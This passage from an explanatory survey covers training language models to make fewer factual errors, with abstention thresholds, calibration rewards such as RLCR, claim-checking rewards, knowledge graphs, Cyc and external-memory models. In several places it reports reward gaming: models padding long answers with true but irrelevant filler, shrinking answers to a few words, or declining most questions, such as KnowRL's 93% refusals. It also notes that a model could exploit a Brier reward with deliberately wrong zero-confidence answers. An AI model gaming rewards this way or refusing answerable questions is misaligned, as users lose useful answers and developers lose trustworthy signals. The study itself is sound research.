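Raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the middle one removed about seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it from the middle to the highest cut errors by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. That second increase is worthwhile only for someone who considers an error at least 1.7 times as bad as a right answer is good.

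These methods need an answer key, but only for the training questions. The improvement carried over to question sets that weren't used in training, so the models learned something general about when they were likely to be wrong. By contrast, a developer has to supply each new fact a model learns. OpenAI also points out that abstaining can be easier for a small model, since one with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

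### Rewarding accurate confidence

Whoever sets a fixed confidence threshold decides for every user when an answer is too uncertain to give. If the model instead gives its best answer and states its confidence, each user can set their own threshold. A user who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good would ignore answers with less than 75% confidence.

The stated number is hard to reward because a training program can check whether an answer was right, but not how likely it was to be right. Statisticians solve this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to someone who states the true probability.

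The best-known example is the Brier score. If *q* is the stated confidence, and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (a − q)². When the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The gap has to be squared because, if the penalty were just the distance between *a* and *q*, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward overconfidence.

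The Brier score alone would make a bad training reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a reward for being right:

reward = a − (q − a)².

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be right, and the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose confidence is easier to state accurately. A best guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate error stated with zero confidence earns 0.

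Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score, for example, has a penalty that grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an honest answer at 60% confidence would receive about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would still receive 0, which is a higher reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to answer. Calibration error in the table is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over ten groups of answers sorted by confidence.

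| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on and reduced accuracy by less than one point. On other kinds of questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, less than half the gap under the ordinary reward. Most of the improvement came from changing the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to reflect on its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

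Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A model that got 62% of questions right and claimed 62% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader couldn't tell which answers to trust. A second measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the RLCR model on HotpotQA, this was 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar kinds of question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly penalize such contradictions.

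Later work builds on both ideas. *RL-ARC* (2026) also adds the Brier score to a reward for correct answers. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model's uncertainty in words. They asked a model each training question six times, then sorted the questions into four "knowledge states" by whether any answer was right and whether all six agreed in meaning. The model sees the state in its prompt. The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus a bonus or penalty of up to 2 points based on the state.

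As written, this formula doesn't reward abstention. The state is the same for every answer to a question, so every answer gets the same bonus, and a refusal scores no better than an error. With Llama3-8B, the complete system correctly answered 74.3% of the questions the model knew. It responded correctly to 45.7% of all questions, counting appropriate refusals of unknown questions as correct. But the system also corrects its answers with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, so these figures don't show how much the reward contributed.

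### Error rates without search

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues also shows how often leading models were wrong in early 2026. The error and abstention rates below are derived from their published scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point. Each arrow goes from the rate for a single answer to the rate with the consistency check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
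|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5, but the two models were wrong about equally often because Claude left a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini almost none. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure, so these error rates are much higher than a typical user would see, but they show that large models still often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions wrong as the smaller GPT-5-mini, although it also got three times as many right.

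Figures for newer models are less certain. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* gives second-hand results from April 2026 for AA-Omniscience, a test of obscure knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It reports that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy, the highest on that test at the time, and an 86% hallucination rate. These add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. They make sense if the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. In that case, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%.

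The article puts the same rate at 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If these figures are right, developers were still making very different choices about abstention in spring 2026, and the model with the highest accuracy was also the most likely to guess.

### What abstention leaves undone

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence for premise 4 in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. For short questions, their reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward than refusing only above 10% confidence. They trained MiMo-7B, a small reasoning model from Xiaomi, partly on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset.

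On SimpleQA, the model cut its errors from 51.1% to 12.4% by declining to answer more often, while its accuracy stayed at 1.9%. The answers it still gave were right about 13% of the time, just above the reward's 10% threshold for answering. With a larger penalty for errors, it would probably have answered even fewer questions.

On TriviaQA's test questions, however, errors fell from 61.5% to 26.9% and accuracy rose from 36.5% to 43.3%. Errors dropped sharply in the first 40 steps of training, and most of the gain in accuracy came later. Premise 4 is therefore too pessimistic about facts a model sometimes recalls, because the same reward can make it recall them more reliably. The premise holds for facts the model almost never produces, which include most of those in SimpleQA for a model of this size.

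Abstention does not remove every error either. At the 95% threshold that Hilton mentioned, a perfectly calibrated model could still be wrong in up to 50 of every 1,000 answers. A 99% threshold requires a penalty of 99 and still permits up to 10 errors per 1,000 answers. No finite penalty brings the number to zero unless the model is certain of everything it says. Real models are less well calibrated, especially on unfamiliar questions, so answers given with 95% confidence may be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

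The trained MiMo-7B leaves about 86% of SimpleQA's questions unanswered. This is better than the false answers it gave before, but users who need the correct answers still have to find them elsewhere.

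## Rewarding long answers for checked claims

Rewards for single answers score a reply as right, wrong or withheld. A biography or an explanation of a disease may contain thirty statements, most of them true and a few false. A model that is unsure of five should leave out those five rather than withhold the whole answer. If premise 4 holds here too, rewards for truth should make long answers more accurate only by making them less informative.

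### From a reply to a score

Usually, a language model first splits the reply into atomic claims, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims, about her birthplace, her year of birth and her prizes. For each claim, a program searches a source such as Wikipedia or the web, and a model judges whether the retrieved passages support the claim. If the passages support S of the T claims, the reply's precision is S/T.

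FActScore, an early tool of this kind, checks biographies against Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later one, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results. Developers use such tools because human fact-checking is slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite a study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

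A claim marked unsupported may still be true, because the search may have missed the evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two people who labeled 300 claims. Where the two people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Error rates from such tools are therefore probably too high.

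### Ten claims, two of them false

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and two are false, so its precision is 80%. Deleting the two false claims raises precision to 100%. Precision stays at 100% if six of the true claims are deleted too, but then the reader learns only that the person was a composer and lived in Vienna.

Training can favor mass deletion because the model often can't identify which two claims are false. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being right raises expected precision only when p > S/T, the answer's current precision. If an answer is 80% right so far, even a claim with a 75% chance of being true lowers the expected score. The probability a claim needs to be worth adding therefore rises with the answer's precision, whereas a fixed penalty for errors keeps it constant.

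To counter this, researchers also measure coverage. They choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and define recall R as S/K, capped at 1. The score F1@K combines precision P and recall as 2PR/(P + R). The table uses K = 10 and includes two other scores. The first is all or nothing, like the claim check Wang and colleagues used for long answers when training MiMo-7B. The second divides the number of supported claims by T + 1 instead of T.

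| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | All or nothing | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight true claims, two false | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Two false claims deleted | 100% | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Eight claims deleted | 100% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |

Precision and the all-or-nothing score are the same for the useful answer in the second row and the useless one in the third. The other two scores differ, but they count every claim equally, regardless of importance. K is also somewhat arbitrary. Amatya and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that a group of models made, and found that changing the group could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a list of facts taken from documents retrieved for the question.

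Precision can be misleading. Amatya and colleagues compared a retrained version of FAITH, the method that put a model's knowledge state in its prompt, with the untrained model and four other methods. On biographies, FAITH had the highest precision but by far the lowest F1@K. Its biographies averaged 3 words, down from 274 for the untrained model, because its fine-tuning data consisted of short answers.

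### Preferences without human raters

In 2023, Tian and colleagues used claim checking to create training data. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people, scored them with FActScore, and treated the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the preferred one. This gave them up to 45 pairs per person without human comparisons. They then used the pairs for direct preference optimization.

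When writing about 59 other people, the resulting version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights had a 58% lower error rate than Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with ordinary RLHF. On questions about medical conditions, the rate was 40% lower.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no source. A program turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. Only the version that used Wikipedia produced both more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning.

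### Reasoning models and a three-part reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether models that reason before answering make fewer errors in long replies. It compares two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't reason first. The table gives the percentage of claims for which VeriScore found no support. The last two columns show Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) before and after the paper's training method.

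| Test set | Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 26.4 | 43.3 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 40.0 | 20.6 |
| FAVA | 42.2 | 55.7 | 37.0 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 34.3 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 44.5 | 39.8 | 20.3 |
| Biography | 73.5 | 84.5 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 52.9 |
| Factory-Hard | 77.4 | 86.1 | 77.7 | 85.2 | 77.8 | 45.2 |
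| FactBench-Hard | 37.8 | 53.9 | 37.1 | 49.9 | 46.7 | 22.9 |
| Average | 48.6 | 61.7 | 45.0 | 55.3 | 55.0 | 31.9 |

Both reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on every set. QwQ-32B still gave more supported claims than its counterpart, but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code rather than factual accuracy.

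Their own reward has three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first part is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when a reply makes no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. In the third, W is 1 if a language model rates the reply above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. A reply in the wrong format gets −1.

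Reinforcement learning needs these scores while the model is writing thousands of replies, but VeriScore took about two minutes to score each one. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and checks in parallel. They had Llama write ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts.

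The table shows averages over the six test sets for different weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's reply over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
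| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding factuality alone increased the number of supported claims here rather than producing the useless two-claim answer, perhaps because the 1 in the denominator favors longer answers of equal precision. But the answers became less relevant. Adding the reward for detail improved both precision and the count of supported claims, but the judge rated the answers even lower because the model had padded them with true, general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

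The relevance term raised the win rate above 50%. Chen and colleagues chose the version with λ = 0 as their main model, so their best-known results come from only two of the three parts. That model made 5.5 more supported claims per answer than the original and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones. If these figures are right, premise 4 is too pessimistic about long answers, because the model added supported claims as well as leaving out unsupported ones.

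The figures need independent confirmation, because VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, though with different underlying models, and no human checked the results. Amatya and colleagues retrained the method with a tenth of the published training steps, adjusting only a small add-on to the network. On biographies, their precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% and the number of supported claims fell, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a rise in precision from 25.9% to 47.1%. A run that short can't refute the original result. Amatya and colleagues also compared five methods on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama, and none gave a substantial gain, but they again used less training than the original papers.

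More damaging, their analysis found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, even with the relevance term switched on. About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained such filler. Other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares, so the reward may not have caused the filler.

### Holding a model to what it already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, base their reward on premise 2. If training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, the reward should encourage the model to state all of that knowledge and nothing beyond it. Their method, KLCF, first samples eight answers to each question from the base model. A program extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia,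 become a checklist for that question. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to score how likely any claim is to be true.

Reinforcement learning then needs no further searches. Suppose the checklist has ten facts and a reply states six, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the checklist is 6/7. The small model also scores every claim in the reply for truth, including claims outside the checklist. In the best version, recall and checklist precision each count for a quarter of the reward and the truth scores count for half. Calculating the reward took about 2 seconds per reply, compared with 11 for FActScore.

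For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, the FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.78 but precision rose only from 0.69 to 0.70, so most of the improvement there was in coverage. With the truth scores alone, the FActScore reached 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. With the checklist alone, recall on LongWiki rose slightly and precision fell slightly.

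Li and colleagues acknowledge that KLCF can reinforce the base model's mistakes, although checking against Wikipedia reduces this risk. They designed KLCF not to teach the model new facts.

### Facts inside the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through invented steps, and rewarding only the answer then encourages the invention. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning instead of a long reply. It splits the text a model writes before its answer into atomic facts and rewards the share that a knowledge base supports, up to 1 point. The model also gets 1 point for the right format or −1 for the wrong one, plus 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for a refusal or −1 for an error.

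On 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers from a reasoning model with 7 billion weights fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Right answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five questions. This is the exchange premise 4 describes.

The reward for facts probably contributed little to the drop in wrong answers. When only format and facts were rewarded, 80.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% for format alone. Rewarding format and the final answer, but not facts, gave 60.7%, close to the full method's result. On the Chinese version of SimpleQA, leaving out the reward for facts lowered the error rate from 58.3% to 41.0%. The reward for facts did seem to help with science questions. Adding it to the format reward raised accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level test, from 39.4% to 47.5%.

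The scoring of the final answer explains the refusals. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is more than a refusal earns only when *p* is above two-thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the model that Ren and colleagues released on 500 SimpleQA questions. The model declined 93% of them, up from 10% before training, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because accuracy was measured only on the questions it answered.

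### A checklist for every question

KLCF's checklist can't include an important fact that the base model never mentioned. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the all-or-nothing reward, instead uses a rubric for each question that lists up to 25 points a good answer should or could cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a version, using reference documents when available, and a third model merged the two.

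Until an answer covers every required point, its coverage score is 0.8 times the share it covers. Optional points can then add up to 0.2. An answer with four of five required points scores 0.64 however many optional points it includes. One with all five and half of the optional points scores 0.9. The full reward is

0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

where C is coverage, W is again a win over the original model's reply, and G is 1 only if the answer has no unsupported sentence. Because the three parts add up, one unsupported sentence costs half a point but doesn't cancel the credit for coverage.

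The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In the table, "Clean" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentences.

| Reward | Qwen, clean | Qwen, coverage | Qwen, claims | Llama, clean | Llama, coverage | Llama, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4 | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0.36 | 19.4 |
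| Support only (G) | 41.2 | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51.2 | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Rubric only (C) | 9.7 | 0.55 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| All three | 27.3 | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 0.46 | 17.8 |

With G alone, Llama's answers came to contain fewer than half as many claims. In early runs they shortened so fast that the researchers added a penalty for very short replies. G alone also lowered Qwen's win rate in creative writing, which doesn't involve checking facts, from 20.8% to 10.8%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 29.2%.

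The combined reward improved both support and coverage on average, but many of the test questions came with documents the model could use. When it had to write biographies from memory, more than 99% of the answers from every trained version of Qwen contained at least one unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of knowledge about the people, which their training did not supply.

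### Whether this is still human feedback

None of these methods has a person compare two answers to decide which is more accurate. Tian and colleagues used a preference-tuning algorithm, but a program supplied the preferences. KLCF does include a reward model for human preferences, with a weight of 0.1, to keep answers readable. The gains in accuracy are therefore evidence for reinforcement learning and preference tuning as techniques, but not for human preference as a signal of truth, and they do not affect premise 3.

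Advocates of a belief store can also point out that training already depends on an outside record, since FActScore, VeriScore, KLCF and KnowRL all compare a model's claims with one. The choice of record also matters. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Such training therefore rewards a model for agreeing with a particular source.

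KLCF's checklist is closer to a full belief store than Wikipedia or the web, because it is an explicit list of statements that a program has checked and that developers can read, correct and reuse in later training runs. However, the finished model can't consult it. An advocate of belief stores might ask why developers who have built such a list don't let the model use it when it answers.

One reply is that the finished model makes fewer errors even without access to the record used in training. As with short questions, the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data, such as the 59 people in Tian and colleagues' test. The fact that developers need the record to train a model therefore doesn't show that the model needs it to answer questions.

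The training signal doesn't have to come from a record either. Half of the prompts in the rubric experiment had no reference document, and the judge relied on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on a model's own estimate of whether its claims were true. Precision on LongWiki rose from 0.44 to 0.57, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.50. This was a worse result than KLCF achieved with its Wikipedia checks.

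The reply shows that a model can make fewer errors without a store, but it is less convincing as evidence that a model can be reliable without one. VeriScore still found no support for about a third of the claims made by Chen and colleagues' main model, and for 53% of those in its biographies. Even allowing for true claims that VeriScore wrongly rejected, that is a lot of errors. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the model a search engine so that it can look up uncertain details before answering.

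## Looking facts up in text and in knowledge graphs

Premise 5 is that an explicit belief store supplies what a language model lacks. A simpler option is to let the model consult an outside source, either a collection of text or a knowledge graph, before it answers. If such lookups remove most factual errors, the models mainly lacked facts, and a belief store would have to offer something more.

### One question through a knowledge graph

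A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. To answer "What is the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born?", a program needs three of them:

- (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm)
- (Ulm, country, Germany)
- (Germany, capital, Berlin)

The question comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, in which Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash connected a language model to Wikidata, the public knowledge graph. The model picks out the names in the question. A program then searches Wikidata for each name and returns a list of candidates with short descriptions, and the model chooses the one that fits. This is called entity linking. Every entry has its own identifier, so once the model has chosen the physicist, later steps can't confuse him with a hospital named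 after him.

Next, the model lists the codes of the entry's properties to look up (P569 is the date of birth, for example). A program translates these into a query in SPARQL, a query language for graphs, and returns the values. If these aren't enough, the model can write its own SPARQL query or read the start of the Wikipedia article. It then writes the answer.

A single query can also follow the whole path. It asks for every *x* for which some place *a* and some country *b* make all three of these triples part of the graph:

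(Einstein, place of birth, a), (a, country, b), (b, capital, x)

Database programmers call this a join. It works the same way for an obscure person, as long as the triples exist.

Developers can also use a graph to check an answer after the model has written it. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose describe one such system, FLEEK, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*. FLEEK splits a reply into claims, compares each claim with a triple, labels it as supported, unsupported or questionable, and suggests corrections. If a model had answered "Munich" when asked for Germany's capital, such a check would find Berlin in the graph and could reject the answer, because a country normally has one capital. A claim that someone has a third child is harder to reject, because a graph that lists two children may be incomplete.

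### The same question through text search

A text search splits its documents into passages and ranks them by how well they match the question. One common formula, BM25, favours passages that contain the question's words, especially the rare ones. Other systems turn the question and the passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and look for passages whose vectors are close to the question's. Either way, the language model receives the top few passages along with the question.

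For the Einstein question, the top passages would probably say that he was born in Ulm. The search may miss the sentence that names Berlin as the capital, because it is in an article about Germany that shares few words with the question. The model must then supply the capital from its training or search again. Any model can supply Berlin, but if the birthplace were obscure, it might need the missing passage.

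A graph therefore has an advantage on questions with several steps. It also returns the exact value requested, while a text search returns passages that the model has to read. A graph is easier to correct, too. If it gives the wrong birthplace, one edit changes every later answer that depends on that fact, whereas the same mistake in text may be on dozens of pages. The two methods differ less in provenance, the record of where a claim came from. A query log shows exactly which triples a system fetched, and a text search can also show the passages it found.

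Looking facts up in a knowledge graph can also omit context. Wikidata can attach dates to a statement, but the standard request that Alsayyed and colleagues used doesn't fetch them. Such a request for Einstein's spouse would return both of his wives but not when he was married to each, which a sentence in a biography would usually make clear.

### The case for Cyc

Lenat and Marcus think knowledge graphs are too limited for a trustworthy system, and call such restricted languages "baby-talk". A list of triples has no general way to distinguish "Every Swede has a king", where all Swedes share one, from "Every Swede has a mother", where they don't. It also can't easily represent what one government hopes another believes. Cyc, Lenat's project, uses a much richer logical language that can express both.

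The richer language let Cyc's staff write general rules instead of listing facts. For example, one rule is that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one is part of the other. From this, Cyc can work out that mice aren't moose, without a separate entry for each of the about 100 million ways to pair up 10,000 kinds of living thing. By combining rules, Cyc can answer questions that no text addresses, such as how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had.

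Cyc gives the chain of reasoning behind each answer and the source of every step, so a person can find any faulty step. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain ran for about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient's vitamin D would be slightly high, which researchers could check in a database. Lenat and Marcus suggest that Cyc could similarly help language models by rejecting claims they make up and supplying reasons for their correct ones.

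Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of reasoning are risky because the rules are only usually true. If ten independent steps each hold 95% of the time, the conclusion is safe only about 60% of the time. Speed was another problem. Cyc's general reasoning program, kept as a last resort, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialized programs.

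Critics have mostly objected to the labor and money Cyc required. *CYC*, an earlier article by Lenat, reports that a person-century of work produced about a million handwritten axioms, or 10,000 per person-year. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is 15,000 rules per person-year and nearly $7 per rule. Lenat had expected Cyc to eventually learn on its own by reading, but this never happened, according to a longer extract from Liu's essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is "often not deep and broad enough".

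Cyc has defenders, including the AI researcher Ken Forbus. Marcus quotes him in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023* as noting that billion-fact databases are now common in industry, but that none matches Cyc in the range of thoughts it can express. Liu concludes that Cyc shows no sign of general intelligence, but that is a much harder test than making fewer false statements.

Cyc's staff wrote its rules of thumb by hand, but Cyc looks up most of the individual facts it uses on the internet or in databases. To find an obscure chemist's birthday, it would depend on the same sources as a chatbot with a search engine. Its rules could help with mistakes of common sense and inference, but errors from pretraining mainly involve facts that can't be predicted from rules.

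### Models that keep their facts outside the weights

Ordinary retrieval doesn't change what a model has memorized in its weights, including the mistakes. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start.

They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used the marked documents to train a smaller model that marked all of Wikipedia. For example, the marked version of "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769" has a request for Napoleon's date of birth just before the date, followed by the value that a database would return. Together, the requests and values formed a database of 54.6 million triples. Writing that many entries by hand at Cyc's rate would have taken about 3,600 person-years, though Cyc's general rules take more thought to write than a date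 does.

Pretraining then proceeded as usual except for one change to the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens), summed over every position t that is not in M

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and M is the set of positions that hold returned values. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write a request in the right place and to continue sensibly after the value, but it doesn't make "1769" any more probable. When the trained model writes a request, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, and the model then continues the text.

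With 382 million weights, the model reached a FActScore of 31.9% on biographies, compared with 14.0% for a model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. On T-REx, a test of completing statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian…" (the answer is "actor"), lookups raised the score from 52.0% to 58.1%. When the researchers switched the database off, the two scores fell to 12.8% and 38.5%, which is good evidence that many of the facts were stored only in the database and not in the model's weights. On general language tests, the model did about as well as the one trained without lookups.

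Removing a fact is also easy. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5% of the material. The model's other abilities did not decline, and its answers on that material became statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never seen it. Training a model to forget the same material damaged related knowledge.

A year later, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the triples with short pieces of text. Their model writes only a marker where it needs a fact. The network's internal state at the marker is a vector, *f*, and a program returns the piece of text whose stored vector is closest to it. To train this search, the researchers paired each marked fact with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and gave the question a vector *q* from the same network. One half of the extra loss is

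−log [ e^(f·q/τ) / Σₖ e^(f·qₖ/τ) ]

where f·q measures how similar the two vectors are, the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as *f* moves towards its own question and away from the others. The other half does the same starting from the question.

This memory has about 240 million entries built from Wikipedia. For comparison, the team extracted 145 million triples from the same text. The memory is less like a belief store than a database of triples is. Each entry points to its source document, but it may hold only the words "August 15th, 1769", indexed by a vector that no person can read. A fact stated in fifty articles can also have fifty entries, so correcting it means finding all of them.

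### Comparing the kinds of lookup

Feldman and colleagues compared the two kinds of memory in models with 360 million weights, all trained on Wikipedia. The first four columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives the FActScore for biographies. PopQA here contains only questions about rarely viewed subjects, and SimpleQA Verified is a revised set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions.

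| Memory | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Pieces of text | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |

Triples helped on every test, but pieces of text helped much more on all of them except T-REx, whose questions are built from triples. So an outside memory's accuracy doesn't come from formal structure, at least for questions like these. Part of the difference comes from the search method, since the model did worse when it searched the same text with ordinary written questions instead of vectors.

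They also compared the text memory with ordinary text search, this time in models trained on a larger body of web text. The search added four 100-word Wikipedia passages to each question.

| Lookup | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Text search | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Text memory | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Both | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

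Both methods scored higher than no lookup on all four tests. The memory did better on rare subjects and on SimpleQA Verified, and text search did better on trivia and on completing statements. Using both gave the highest score on every test, though the gain over the better single method was too small to mean much on PopQA and T-REx.

Premise 4 would lead one to expect these gains. MiMo-7B's accuracy on SimpleQA was 1.9% after training with a reward for truth. A model about a twentieth of its size answered 15% to 28% of very similar questions correctly once it could look things up. Plain text search of web pages, without a belief store, was enough for much of this improvement.

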